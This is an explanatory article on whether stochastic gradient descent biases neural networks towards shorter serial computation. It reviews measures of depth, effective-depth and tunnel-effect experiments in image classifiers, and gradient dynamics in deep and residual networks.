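# Does stochastic gradient descent favour shorter serial computation?

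## What does it mean for training to favour shorter serial computation?

Researchers train almost all neural networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a close variant. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and it computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, applies a simple non-linear function to each sum (often one that replaces negative values with zero) and passes the results to the next layer. A forward pass is one run through all the layers, from input to output.

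Training starts from random weights. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs lie from the right answers, and calculus gives the gradient of that loss: for each weight, how fast the loss rises or falls as the weight changes. Gradient descent moves every weight a small way in the direction that lowers the loss, computes the gradient afresh and repeats. The stochastic version estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at a time, which makes each step cheap but noisy. If $w$ stands for the weights, $\eta$ for the step size (the learning rate) and $L_B$ for the loss on the batch, one step is

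$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla L_B(w).$$

Many training runs add weight decay, which also shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, so that a weight stays large only if the gradient keeps restoring it. With $\lambda$ for the strength of the decay, the step becomes

$$w \leftarrow (1 - \eta\lambda)\,w - \eta \nabla L_B(w).$$

A large network usually has more weights than it needs to fit its training examples, so many settings of the weights fit equally well. These settings differ only on inputs outside the training data, or only in how they arrive at the same answers. Implicit bias is the tendency of a training procedure such as SGD to reach some of these settings rather than others. *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (2021) describes this selection as happening without a regularising term added to the loss. Weight decay is an explicit addition by that standard,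 although it may affect the form of the learned computation in ways nobody planned. Writers on AI alignment often use a wider term, inductive bias, which also covers the influence of the network's design.

The forum post *How likely is deceptive alignment?* describes an image classifier trained on two classes that differ in both shape and colour, then tested on the same shapes with the colours swapped. The post reports that the classifier always follows the colour, though a shape detector would have fitted the training images just as well. The example shows a preference for colour but doesn't show what causes it. Colour is present in the raw pixel values, while shape takes some computation to extract, so the design of the network and the form of the data might explain the result without any contribution from SGD.

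The same question applies to the length of a computation. Some solutions need a long chain of steps, each depending on the result of the one before, while others reach the same answer by doing more of the work in parallel. If both kinds fit the data, does SGD tend to find the one with the shorter chain?

### Four costs of one computation

A small example helps define "shorter". A permutation of five objects is a way of rearranging them, and there are 120 such permutations. Performing one permutation and then another is equivalent to performing a single permutation, called their composition. Suppose the task is to find the composition of eight permutations, given in order.

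The obvious way to compose eight permutations is a chain, which composes the first two, then composes the result with the third, and so on. This takes 7 compositions, and each has to wait for the one before it. A tree composes the first permutation with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, all at the same time. It then composes the four results in pairs, and then the last two. This also takes 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 compositions, but only 3 rounds. The tree gives the right answer because composition is associative, so changing the grouping doesn't change the result as long as the permutations stay in order. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, use the general rule that a tree of depth $\log_2 n$ can combine $n$ inputs under any associative operation. With 1,024 permutations, the chain would take 1,023 steps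 in a row and the tree would take 10.

A third method is to work out every answer in advance and store it in a lookup table. Looking up an answer then takes a single step, but the table needs $120^8$ entries, about $4.3 \times 10^{16}$.

The forum post *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* lists four measures one might use to compare such methods: description length, the number of steps a machine runs, circuit size and circuit depth.

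Description length is the length of the shortest program that computes a given mapping from inputs to outputs. *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, another forum post, contrasts two rules for classifying images. A rule that depends on whether the number of black pixels is even has a short program. A rule that gives 0 for some randomly chosen pixel patterns and 1 for all the rest needs a long program, because the program has to contain a big table. Strictly, description length is a property of the mapping and not of the method used to compute it, so the chain, the tree and the table, which all compute the same mapping, have equal description lengths. The lengths differ only if one measures each method as written out in full.

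Running time counts the operations of a machine that does one thing at a time. The chain and the tree each take 7 compositions, and the table takes one look-up. Running time also depends on the type of machine, so "the fastest algorithm" is only defined once the machine is specified. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, a post surveying proposals to penalise computation during training, gives the textbook example of checking that a string of length $N$ consists of some number of zeros followed by the same number of ones. A Turing machine (the standard idealised computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape) takes time proportional to $N \log N$ with one tape, and time proportional to $N$ with two.

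Circuit size and serial depth are defined on a different model of computation, the circuit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a circuit as a graph without loops in which each node, or gate, performs one simple operation on the numbers its incoming wires carry. Circuit size is the total number of gates. Every gate runs regardless of the input, so easy inputs take as much work as hard ones, and every entry of the lookup table counts towards the size. Serial depth is the number of steps on the longest path from an input to an output, which is the time the computation would take with as many processors as gates.

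| | Chain | Tree | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description, written out in full | short | short, slightly longer | about $4.3 \times 10^{16}$ entries |
| Running time, one operation at a time | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| Circuit size | 7 | 7 | about $4.3 \times 10^{16}$ |
| Serial depth | 7 | 3 | 1 |

A penalty on total work does not distinguish the chain from the tree, whereas a penalty on depth favours the tree. On its own, though, a depth penalty would favour the table over both. Brown-Cohen and colleagues face the same problem when they define the depth of a network, so they admit only circuits whose size is at most polynomial in the number of the network's parameters. A real network's finite size imposes a similar limit. It has no room for the table's $10^{16}$ entries, which leaves only the chain and the tree to compare.

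Even the table's depth of 1 depends partly on counting a look-up as one operation. If the elementary step is instead a choice between two values based on a single bit, the table is deeper than the tree. Naming one of 120 permutations takes 7 bits, so naming eight takes 56, and finding the right entry in the table takes 56 choices in a row. Composing two permutations is a look-up on 14 bits, so the tree's three rounds of composition give it a depth of 42, compared with the table's 56.

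### A fixed number of layers

If "shorter" meant less time on the clock, SGD could not favour shorter computations. A network with $L$ layers always runs $L$ layers. Its designer fixes its structure, size and running time before training starts, and SGD changes only the weights. The network therefore takes exactly as long to run whether it has learned the tree or the chain. A language model that writes out a chain of thought, the intermediate text before its answer, can run more forward passes and so more serial steps, but the number of steps within each pass is fixed.

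So "shorter" has to mean that fewer layers do necessary work. Take a ten-layer network in which each layer can carry out one round of compositions. If it has learned the chain, seven layers compose and three merely pass numbers along. If it has learned the tree, three layers can do everything and seven have nothing to contribute. Idling is especially easy in a residual network, where each block adds its output to its input:

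$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + f_\ell(x_\ell).$$

Here $x_\ell$ is the signal that enters block $\ell$ and $f_\ell$ is what the block computes from it. When $f_\ell$ is zero, the signal passes through unchanged. A layer in a plain network can also pass its input through unchanged, but it needs particular weights to do so. The network's design therefore affects how readily spare layers leave the signal unchanged, even before SGD starts.

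The number of layers in use still need not equal the serial depth. The tree's first four compositions do not depend on one another, but a network need not do them in the same layer. It could do each of the seven compositions in its own layer. Deleting any of those layers would spoil the answer, so an experimenter who deletes layers one at a time would count seven. One who traces which results depend on which would count three, because no result passes through more than three compositions on its way to the output. Effective depth, the number of layers that a trained network needs for its answer, therefore makes sense only with a stated measure. Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks*, use a third measure, the first layer at which assigning each example to the nearest class average already separates the classes.

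Layers are also a coarse unit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the elementary steps in a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output, where each step operates on at most two numbers. The first hidden layer takes 2 steps, a multiplication and the non-linear function. The second takes 4, because summing four products adds two rounds of addition. The output layer takes 3, for a total of 9 steps in three layers. For the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 language model, the same kind of count gives an upper bound of 11,662 steps in one forward pass at the maximum input length. A network could shorten its computation a good deal inside its layers while still using every layer, so counting layers would not reveal the change.

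Their formal definition also takes a network's depth to be the least depth of *any* circuit of permitted size that computes the same function. A network that runs the chain and a network that runs the tree agree on every input, so the definition gives them equal depth. That is suitable for bounding how much reasoning a language model could do without writing any of it down. But a claim about what SGD favours is a claim about how the trained network actually performs its task, and only measurements of the network's internals, or of its behaviour after an intervention, can settle that.

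### The hypothesis and a test for it

In 2022 a commenter on the forum LessWrong stated the general idea in reply to *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, a post about adding penalties on computation to training in the hope of ruling out deceptive models. The commenter asked about research indicating that SGD on deep networks already has a "minimal depth inductive bias", and cited three papers. The paper by Galanti and colleagues is about effective depth. *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks* describes a tendency towards functions whose outputs vary in few independent directions, and *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* describes short routes through image classifiers. The commenter added that, if such a bias exists, finding its mechanism and intervening on it would be the most straightforward way to tune how strongly a network favours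 speed.

The hypothesis that SGD favours shorter serial computation is reasonable, but the three papers study different quantities: the layer at which classes become separable, the rank of a function, and the length of the routes that matter for a decision. A network could score low on all three even if SGD had not favoured a shorter solution over a longer one. Evidence supports the hypothesis as stated only if the network can express the longer solution, the shorter one appears more often than expected from chance or the architecture, and changing the optimiser changes the result.

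To test for this bias, the network must be able to express both solutions. A five-layer network of the kind described above cannot fit the seven-step chain, so finding the tree in it is no evidence about SGD. The tree also saves layers only if the network is wide enough to do several compositions in one layer. If each layer can do just one, the tree needs seven layers too. Some tasks have no short solution. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that, under widely believed conjectures, low-depth circuits cannot solve every problem that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. Planning in Markov decision processes, a standard model of acting step by step under uncertainty, is one of the problems such circuits could not solve. There, a bias towards low depth could show up only as a failure to learn the task.

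The comparison with chance is harder, because a network's design can allow many more parallel solutions than serial ones. If each layer of the ten-layer network can hold any number of compositions, and each composition must come after the ones it depends on, the seven compositions in the left-to-right chain can be assigned to layers in 120 ways, one for each choice of seven layers out of ten. The seven in the tree can be assigned in 73,644 ways, because separate branches can be placed independently of one another. The ratio of about 600 to 1 is not a probability, because it ignores how many settings of the weights produce each layout. Still, a procedure that chose at random among the solutions that fit might pick the tree most of the time, and it would then be wrong to credit SGD with the choice.

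One can estimate such a baseline by experiment. *Bias of SGD or the Architecture* (2024) compares networks trained by SGD with networks whose weights were drawn at random. Added depth harmed generalisation (accuracy on new data) in much the same way in both groups, so the paper attributes the effect mainly to the architecture. Although this comparison concerned generalisation, the same method would work for serial depth.

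The remaining test varies the optimiser and keeps the network and the data the same. An experimenter can change the batch size or the learning rate, replace random batches with the full data set, or switch off weight decay. If the shorter solution turns up just as often under every setting, the cause probably lies in the architecture or the data. Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, ran this kind of check on a related property, the tendency of weight matrices towards low rank. The tendency grew stronger with smaller batches, higher learning rates and more weight decay, which is good evidence that the optimiser contributes to it. They also found that weight decay was necessary for the effect, so if they had kept it on throughout, they could easily have attributed the effect to SGD alone.

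## Do networks with spare layers leave them unused?

If SGD favours short computations, giving a network more layers than it needs should not increase the number it uses. For example, a twenty-layer image classifier should tell its classes apart at about the same layer as a ten-layer one. Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul tested this in 2022 by training classifiers of different depths on the same images. This is still the most direct test of the hypothesis. The result is clear for plain networks, but its implications for SGD are less clear.

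### The layer at which the classes separate

The measure comes from research on neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in a classifier's training, once the network gets almost every training example right. The outputs of its last hidden layer then cluster by class. Images of cats land near one point and images of ships near another, with the points spread out at equal angles. Assigning an image to the nearest point then gives the same answer as the network's output layer. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) notes that later work found the same clustering in intermediate layers, though weaker.

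To find where in the network this starts, let $f_\ell(x)$ be the list of numbers that layer $\ell$ outputs for input $x$, and let $\mu_{\ell,c}$ be the average of those lists over the training examples of class $c$. The nearest-class-centre classifier at layer $\ell$ picks the class with the closest average:

$$\hat h_\ell(x) = \arg\min_c \lVert f_\ell(x) - \mu_{\ell,c} \rVert.$$

For a network $h$ with $L$ hidden layers and a training set $S$, the $\epsilon$-effective depth is the first layer at which this classifier gets at most a share $\epsilon$ of the training examples wrong:

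$$d^{\epsilon}_S(h) = \min\{\ell \in \{1,\dots,L\} : \mathrm{err}_S(\hat h_\ell) \le \epsilon\}.$$

If no layer passes, the effective depth is $L$.

A layer can pass this test without collapsing each class to a point, which can leave plenty of tightening for later layers. Galanti and colleagues give the example of two classes spread evenly around two circles of radius 1, centred at $(-1, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$. The nearest centre identifies the class, but neither class has shrunk towards a point. The average variance of the two classes divided by the squared distance between their centres is $1/4$, whereas full collapse would give 0.

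According to the minimal depth hypothesis, each data set has a depth $L_0$ such that, in every properly trained network with at least $L_0$ layers, layer $L_0$ and all the layers above it separate the classes. The effective depth should therefore stay the same in networks with more layers. If training instead spread the computation evenly over all $L$ layers, the effective depth would grow in proportion to $L$.

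### Plain networks of different depths

Galanti and colleagues trained convolutional networks (which apply the same small filters across an image) and fully connected ones. They used three standard datasets of small images, each with ten classes: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR10 (colour photographs of animals and vehicles). They trained every network for 500 epochs, or passes through the data, using SGD with batches of 128 images. The learning rate started at 0.1 and fell by a factor of ten at epochs 60, 120 and 160. Momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, was 0.9, and weight decay was $5 \times 10^{-4}$.

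On CIFAR10, in every convolutional network with eight or more hidden layers, the eighth layer and all those above it classified nearly 100% of the training images correctly by nearest centre. The text calls these networks "effectively of depth 7", though the formula appears to give 8. This discrepancy does not affect comparisons between networks, and neither does the choice of $\epsilon$, provided it stays fixed. The choice of $\epsilon$ does affect the reported depth, which falls to 5 for the ten-layer network when 2% errors are allowed.

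For any fixed $\epsilon$, the effective depth hardly changed with the number of layers, on all three data sets and across five random initialisations. The accuracy of each intermediate layer also settled towards a fixed value as the networks got deeper. For example, the fourth layer of a very deep network separates the classes about as well as the fourth layer of a moderately deep one. This is good evidence that plain networks do not spread their computation over all their layers.

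Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, reached a similar result with a different measure. They trained a linear probe on each layer's outputs to predict the image's class, using a weighted sum of those outputs to score each class. In fully connected networks on CIFAR10, the probes neared the network's final accuracy at the fourth layer, whatever the total depth. Adding layers lengthened only the part after that, which they call the tunnel. They call the part before it the extractor.

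In *Leveraging Intermediate Neural Collapse with Simplex ETFs for Efficient Deep Neural Networks*, Liu (2024) also used the nearest-centre measure and found an effective depth of 4 in a five-layer fully connected network trained on Fashion MNIST. This is a small replication because the network had only one spare layer.

### Residual networks use more of their layers

Masarczyk and colleagues found the shortest tunnels in residual networks, even though blocks can idle so easily there that one might expect the longest. The table gives their results on CIFAR10 for a fully connected network, two plain convolutional networks (VGG) and two residual networks (ResNet), all at standard width.

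| Network | Layers | Layer at which a linear probe reaches 95% of the final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 13 | 4 |
| VGG-16 | 16 | 7 |
| VGG-19 | 19 | 7 |
| ResNet-18 | 18 | 13 |
| ResNet-34 | 34 | 20 |

The two VGG networks fit the minimal depth hypothesis, but the two ResNets do not, because the deeper one takes seven more layers to reach the same threshold. Raising that threshold from 95% to 98% of the final accuracy moves the start of ResNet-34's tunnel from layer 20 to layer 29, while VGG-19's stays at layer 7. So probe accuracy in ResNet-34 rises slowly over many layers, with no obvious layer where the useful computation ends.

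Part of the contrast may come from where the designers put the extra layers. VGG-19 has the same first seven convolutional layers as VGG-16, and its three additional layers come later. A ResNet shrinks the image between stages, and ResNet-34 has more layers than ResNet-18 in every stage. If the classes can only separate once the image has shrunk enough, they will separate at a higher layer number in ResNet-34 even if many of its blocks do very little. Probes alone cannot distinguish this from a computation that is really longer.

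Liu also trained small vision transformers with one to four blocks. These models process images using the same residual design as language models. Their effective depth always equalled the number of blocks plus one. Four blocks may be too few for any to be spare, but Liu concludes that the notion of effective depth "does not carry over cleanly" from fully connected networks to transformers.

*What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (2024) raises the possibility that the tunnel is strong on small data sets such as CIFAR10 and weaker on large ones such as ImageNet. Galanti's group and Masarczyk's both used small images in at most 100 classes. The number of classes also affects where the tunnel begins. In ResNet-34 on CINIC-10, a larger set of images with ten classes, it began at layer 17 with all the classes and at layer 9 with 30% of them.

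### What the later layers do

A network cut off at its effective depth and given a nearest-centre classifier would keep almost all of its training accuracy, so in that sense the layers above are unneeded. But this doesn't show that they are unused, because everything the network's own output layer receives passes through them.

Masarczyk and colleagues checked directly whether the tunnel was idle in a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR10. When they reset the tunnel's weights to their values before training, accuracy fell significantly. Training the tunnel had therefore made a difference, even though its weights had changed much less than those in the extractor.

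These layers compress their input, so that by the end of the tunnel the outputs of the fully connected and VGG networks vary in only about as many independent directions as there are classes. *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (2023) describes the process as gradual, with the spread within classes, relative to the spread between them, falling by at least a roughly constant factor at each layer. The paper proves this for linear networks under certain conditions and plots the same trend in trained networks with the usual non-linear function. On that account, the effective depth is only the point on a smooth curve where the error drops below $\epsilon$.

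The compression also makes the later layers less useful for classifying new kinds of images. Masarczyk and colleagues took networks trained on CIFAR10 and tested how well probes could sort images from ten CIFAR100 classes the networks had never seen. The probes usually did best on the last layer before the tunnel. The later layers discard information that the original task doesn't need, which is a real computation with a measurable effect on behaviour.

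The tunnel's computation seems to be very generic, though. The same group trained a VGG-19 on five of the CIFAR10 classes and then on the other five, and saved its extractor and tunnel after each stage. The extractor from the first stage scored 92.0% on the first task with its own tunnel and 92.5% with the tunnel from the second stage. The second tunnel started from the weights of the first, so the swap was a smaller change than it sounds. Shorter networks trained from scratch also did about as well as the full VGG-19, provided they were no shorter than its extractor.

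Liu also replaced the last layers of the five-layer network, before training, with fixed matrices taken from the symmetric arrangement that neural collapse produces. Test accuracy was 89.6% for the ordinary network, 89.4% with one layer fixed, 89.2% with two and 88.5% with three. Liu's earlier layers learned with the fixed layers already in place and could adapt to them. The VGG-19 extractor had instead adapted to a tunnel that the researchers then reset, so the damage from that reset need not contradict Liu's result.

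So in plain networks the steps that decide the class mostly come early, and the remaining layers carry the decision to the output and sharpen it. These experiments support the idea that training favours "shorter serial computation" if that means fewer layers decide the class, but contradict it if that means the later layers do nothing.

### False labels and difficult images

Galanti and colleagues also asked whether harder data requires more layers. They replaced some training labels with random ones, which a network can fit only by memorising individual images. In ten-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR10, with 2% errors allowed, the reported effective depth rose from 5 with clean labels to 6 with 10% or 25% of the labels corrupted. On MNIST, with 1% errors allowed, it rose from 5 to 10 with only 2% of the labels corrupted.

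The jump on MNIST shows that the network fits the false labels late, but not that recognising digits now takes twice as many layers. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so corrupting 2% of the labels produces more than 1,000 false ones, while a threshold of 1% allows only 600 errors. A layer that recognised every digit perfectly and ignored the false labels would therefore fail the test. The first five layers could be doing much the same as before, while the last few memorise the false labels. Consistent with this, the same paper found that the nearest-centre classifiers at intermediate layers tended to be more resilient to the corrupted labels than the full network was.

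A single number for a whole data set doesn't show such differences between examples. Schilling, Metzner and colleagues (2018), in *How deep is deep enough?*, measured how separable the classes are at each hidden layer. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, defined a depth for each image. At the input and at every layer, they found the 30 training images with the closest representations to that image's and took their most common label. The prediction depth is the earliest point at which this label matches the network's final answer, right or wrong, and continues to match it at every later layer.

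They measured prediction depth in a ResNet-18, a VGG-16 and a fully connected network with seven hidden layers, all trained by SGD with momentum. Typical, clear images often had a prediction depth of zero, because the vote on the raw pixels already gave the final answer. Predictions for mislabelled or confusing images tended to settle only at the very end of the network. The ranking of images was similar across random seeds and, to a lesser extent, across architectures. The average depth was lowest for Fashion MNIST and rose through SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR10 to CIFAR100, the order of difficulty most people would guess. *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still uses the measure this way, in a tool for finding images that are hard for a model.

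The link between false labels and depth is also the basis of a bound on test error that Galanti and colleagues derived. Suppose a network trained on one set of examples, $S_1$, gets a share $q$ of a second set, $S_2$, wrong. Relabel $S_2$ with the network's own answers, and the network fits both sets at its usual effective depth. That depth must then be enough to fit data in which a share $q$ of the labels in $S_2$ are false. If a smaller share $p$ of false labels is already known to need more depth than that, $q$ cannot be much larger than $p$. In symbols,

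$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{err}(h)] \le \Pr\big[d^{\epsilon}_{S_1}(h) \ge d^{\epsilon}_{\min}(S_1 \cup \tilde S_2)\big] + (1+\alpha)p + \delta_1 + \delta_2,$$

where $\tilde S_2$ is $S_2$ with a random share $p$ of its labels changed, $d^{\epsilon}_{\min}$ is the least depth at which any network of the given kind separates the data, and the effective depth on the left of the comparison is an average over random initialisations. The $\delta$ terms allow for failures of two assumptions, namely that the network's mistakes fall evenly over the examples and that data with clearly more false labels need at least as much depth. *Neural Collapse* (2022), a review of the field, restates the second of these in detail. Computing the least depth exactly is too hard, so Galanti and colleagues trained five networks of the candidate depth and checked whether the best one separated the data. If SGD missed a solution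 that exists, the bound would come out too favourable. They estimated it at 0.1 on MNIST, 0.2 on Fashion MNIST and 0.66 for a sixteen-layer network on CIFAR10, against actual test errors of about 0.01, 0.10 and 0.27. Those are loose, but the older bounds in their comparison run from thousands upwards, which says nothing about an error rate that cannot exceed 1. One detail of the estimate is odd: the appendix sets $\alpha = 1$ but adds $p$ only once, and adding $2p$ would push the CIFAR10 figure above 1 as well.

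The bound assumes a small effective depth and describes what follows for accuracy on new data. It is not independent evidence that SGD causes the small depth.

### How much of this is due to SGD?

The claim has softened since the first version of the paper. In the abstract of that version, *On the Implicit Bias Towards Minimal Depth of Deep Neural Networks*, Galanti and Galanti (2022) describe gradient-based methods as biased towards networks "of minimal depth" for achieving the clustering. In the abstract of the published version, retitled *Comparative Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul (2023) write that networks trained by SGD "tend to have small effective depths". The weaker wording is right, because an effective depth that stays at 8 as the network grows from ten layers to twenty shows only that the extra layers did not lengthen the early part.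 Some other setting of the weights might still have separated the classes at layer 5, and Galanti and Galanti (2022) accept that the depth SGD finds need not be the lowest possible.

It's also hard to be sure that a longer solution was available, because nobody has written down both a long and a short solution for image classification, as one can for composing permutations. The best evidence comes from Baldock and colleagues, who altered a network to reduce its output margin, the gap between the scores of the winning class and the runner-up. The altered network made its predictions only in the latest hidden layers. Late predictions are therefore possible, so their absence under ordinary training needs explaining. But the intervention targeted the margin, so the explanation might be the loss function, which rewards large margins, rather than the optimiser.

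Weight decay is another possible explanation. Galanti and colleagues kept it at $5 \times 10^{-4}$ in every run they describe, and Liu used the same value. *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* (2024) proves that gradient training with weight decay makes the examples of each class bunch together in some networks with a wide first layer and at least two purely linear layers at the end. The proof concerns the end of the network and does not establish at which layer the classes should first separate. Still, the result makes it risky to credit SGD alone with a pattern that researchers have measured only with weight decay.

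Galanti and colleagues also did not compare SGD with any other way of fitting the data. They varied depth, architecture and labels, and held batch size and the learning-rate schedule fixed. Their experiments therefore establish a regularity in trained networks but not its cause.

Masarczyk and colleagues found that the outputs of a VGG-19's deeper layers shrank within the first 75 training steps to about as many independent directions as there are classes, and stayed there for the rest of training. At the settings Galanti and colleagues used, 75 steps of weight decay would shrink a weight by a few per cent at most, even allowing for momentum, so weight decay is unlikely to have started the tunnel, though it may well help to maintain it. Baldock and colleagues found a related pattern across individual images in 250 VGG-16 networks per data set. The images with small prediction depths were,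 on average, also the ones whose classification settled earliest in training.

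## Why might gradient descent reach short computations first?

Baldock and colleagues found a link between prediction depth and learning time, which suggests that networks may learn short computations first. Researchers have proposed two reasons for this. A weight on a long path through a network may receive a weaker gradient than a weight on a short path. And a chain of steps may not reduce the loss until every step is in place, so gradient descent has no partial improvement to build on.

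Both reasons concern the order in which a network learns solutions. Training could later replace a short solution with a longer one, so evidence about the order does not show which one the trained network uses.

### Weak gradients on long paths

The simplest deep network has one input, one output and $L$ layers with a single weight each, and no non-linear function. Given the input 1, it outputs the product of its weights. Suppose the right output is also 1, and the loss is half the squared error:

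$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - w_1 w_2 \cdots w_L)^2.$$

Gradient descent with very small steps then changes each weight at the rate

$$\frac{dw_i}{dt} = (1 - w_1 w_2 \cdots w_L)\prod_{j \neq i} w_j.$$

The first factor is the remaining error, and the second is the product of all the other weights. If the weights start equal, they stay equal, and each grows at the rate $(1 - w^L)\,w^{L-1}$. If every weight starts at 0.1, this rate is initially about 0.1 in a product of two weights and about 0.0001 in a product of five.

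The error stays close to 1 for most of the run, so one can ignore its shrinking and solve $dw/dt = w^{L-1}$. The time a weight takes to grow from $w_0$ to 1 is

$$T = \ln\frac{1}{w_0} \ \text{ for } L = 2, \qquad T = \frac{w_0^{\,2-L} - 1}{L-2} \ \text{ for } L > 2.$$

| Weights in the product | Time to grow from 0.1 to 1 | Share of that time spent below 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 | 30% |
| 3 | 9 | 56% |
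| 4 | 50 | 76% |
| 5 | 333 | 88% |

One unit of time is $1/\eta$ training steps, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the product of two weights takes about 23 steps and the product of five takes about 3,330. For 88% of the second run, the weights are below 0.2 and the output is below 0.0003. The loss therefore stays nearly flat for a long time and then drops suddenly.

The gap depends heavily on the starting weights. With starting weights of 0.01, the time is 4.6 for two weights and about 333,000 for five. With starting weights of 0.9, the times are 0.11 and 0.12, so depth hardly matters. Real layers have many weights, and designers usually choose the scale of the random starting weights so that signals stay roughly the same size from layer to layer. The penalty on depth is therefore milder than in the table.

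Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, derive a law of the same form for fully connected ReLU networks with small starting weights. Once the weights have lined up in a direction that lowers the loss, their overall size grows exponentially in a two-layer network. In deeper networks it follows a power law, with a long wait at the start. The best available speed along such a direction never falls as layers are added, but it is bounded, so the deeper network still waits longer if the starting weights are small enough.

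The main theorem of Bantzis and colleagues describes the fastest such direction. Along it, the weight matrices in the deeper layers are close to rank one, and the non-linear function has almost no effect in those layers. A deep network's fastest first change therefore puts most of the non-linear computation in the early layers, and the later ones pass on little more than one number per example. This looks like the pattern in trained image classifiers, where early layers determine the class. But the theorem covers only the start of training, and for the later stages they offer a conjecture.

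These waiting times apply to separate networks. What happens when one network contains both a short path and a long one? Take the output to be $a_1 a_2 + b_1 b_2 b_3 b_4 b_5$, with every weight starting at 0.1 and a target of 1. Both paths respond to the same error $e$, so

$$\frac{da}{dt} = e\,a, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = e\,b^4.$$

Dividing one equation by the other eliminates the error and time, which leaves a direct relation between $a$ and $b$. When $a$ has grown from 0.1 to 1, $b$ has grown only from 0.1 to 0.1002. The short path now fits the target, so no error remains, and the long path has barely changed.

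In this example, the order of learning determines the final solution because the short path can fit the whole target, and the weights stop changing once the error is zero. If the short path could reach only 0.9, the remaining error of 0.1 would keep changing the weights on the long path, which would start to grow rapidly after about 3,300 time units. Short solutions that are learned first will therefore tend to last if they fit the data completely, but otherwise the network may well add something longer.

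### Residual links

In a residual version of the same one-number model, each block multiplies its input by $1 + a_i$, where the 1 comes from the skip connection. The gradient for $a_i$ is then proportional to the product of the other factors $1 + a_j$. At the start of training, every $a_j$ is near zero, so this product is close to 1 for any number of blocks, and training no longer begins with a long wait.

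Long paths still carry little, though. With $n$ blocks of equal strength $a$, the output for an input of 1 is

$$(1+a)^n = \sum_{k=0}^{n} \binom{n}{k} a^k.$$

The term for $k$ covers the $\binom{n}{k}$ paths that go through exactly $k$ blocks and skip the others. Each of these paths scales the signal by $a^k$. A network with 54 blocks has $2^{54}$ paths, or about $1.8 \times 10^{16}$, with a mean length of 27 blocks. If each block scales the signal by 0.1, the mean length weighted by contribution is $54 \times 0.1 / 1.1$, or about 4.9 blocks. Paths of five blocks then supply 18% of the output, while paths of 27 blocks, the most numerous, supply about one part in $10^{14}$.

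A network can use every block in a series and still have short paths, with nearly all of the blocks' work done in parallel. Suppose 54 blocks must together double their input, and all start at $a = 0$. Training raises each block's $a$ to about 0.013. Every block then contributes equally, but the weighted mean path length is only 0.7 blocks, and deleting any one block lowers the output by 1.3%.

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, introduced this view of residual networks and measured the paths in a 110-layer classifier they trained on CIFAR10, which had 54 blocks of two layers each. To sample a path of length $k$, they picked $k$ blocks at random, sent the gradient back through those blocks while bypassing the others, and recorded its size at the input. They took 1,000 samples for each length.

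The gradient through a path shrank roughly exponentially with the number of blocks in the path. Veit and colleagues multiplied the gradient at each path length by the number of paths of that length, and found that almost all of the total came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks. These are 0.45% of all paths, and more than 95% of paths have between 19 and 35 blocks. The one-number model fits these figures well. A scale of about 0.26 per block gives a weighted mean of 11 blocks and puts more than 95% of the weight between 5 and 17.

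The estimate adds up the sizes of the path gradients as if they all pointed the same way. If they pointed in unrelated directions, many would cancel, and even shorter paths would account for more of the total. The gradients were also measured after training had finished, so the result doesn't directly show the order in which the network learned.

They then deleted blocks from trained networks. Removing any single layer from a plain 15-layer VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance. Removing one block from the residual network made no noticeable difference, except at the blocks that shrink the image, where the effect was modest. The error was around 20% with 10 of the 54 blocks gone, and performance dropped severely with 20 gone. The error also rose gradually as they swapped more blocks.

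Veit and colleagues argue that deletion mainly removes long paths. By their formula, deleting 10 blocks leaves intact 34% of the five-block paths, 8% of the 11-block paths and 0.04% of the 27-block paths. Short paths do survive more often, but the deletion still removes 92% of the 11-block paths, which are in the middle of the effective range, and an error of 20% is about three times the error of the full network. Deleting one block could equally have a small effect because each block makes only a small adjustment, as in the doubling example.

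The most direct test was to train without long paths. For each batch, Veit and colleagues picked 23 of the 54 blocks at random and trained only those, which centres the path lengths on 11.5 blocks. This network reached an error of 5.96%, against 6.10% for the ordinary one, a difference that was not statistically significant. They matched the two networks by counting paths without weighting them, so the gradient in the retrained network probably came from even shorter paths than they intended.

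So good image classifiers don't need long paths during training. This result is about the final solution, but, as with the effective-depth experiments, nobody knows of a long solution that SGD passed over. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) makes a similar point, though its networks were short by design. With ten parallel functions in each block, a 14-layer network had an error of 6.42%, close to the 6.37% of a 110-layer network with the same number of parameters. An 8-layer version had an error of 7.37%.

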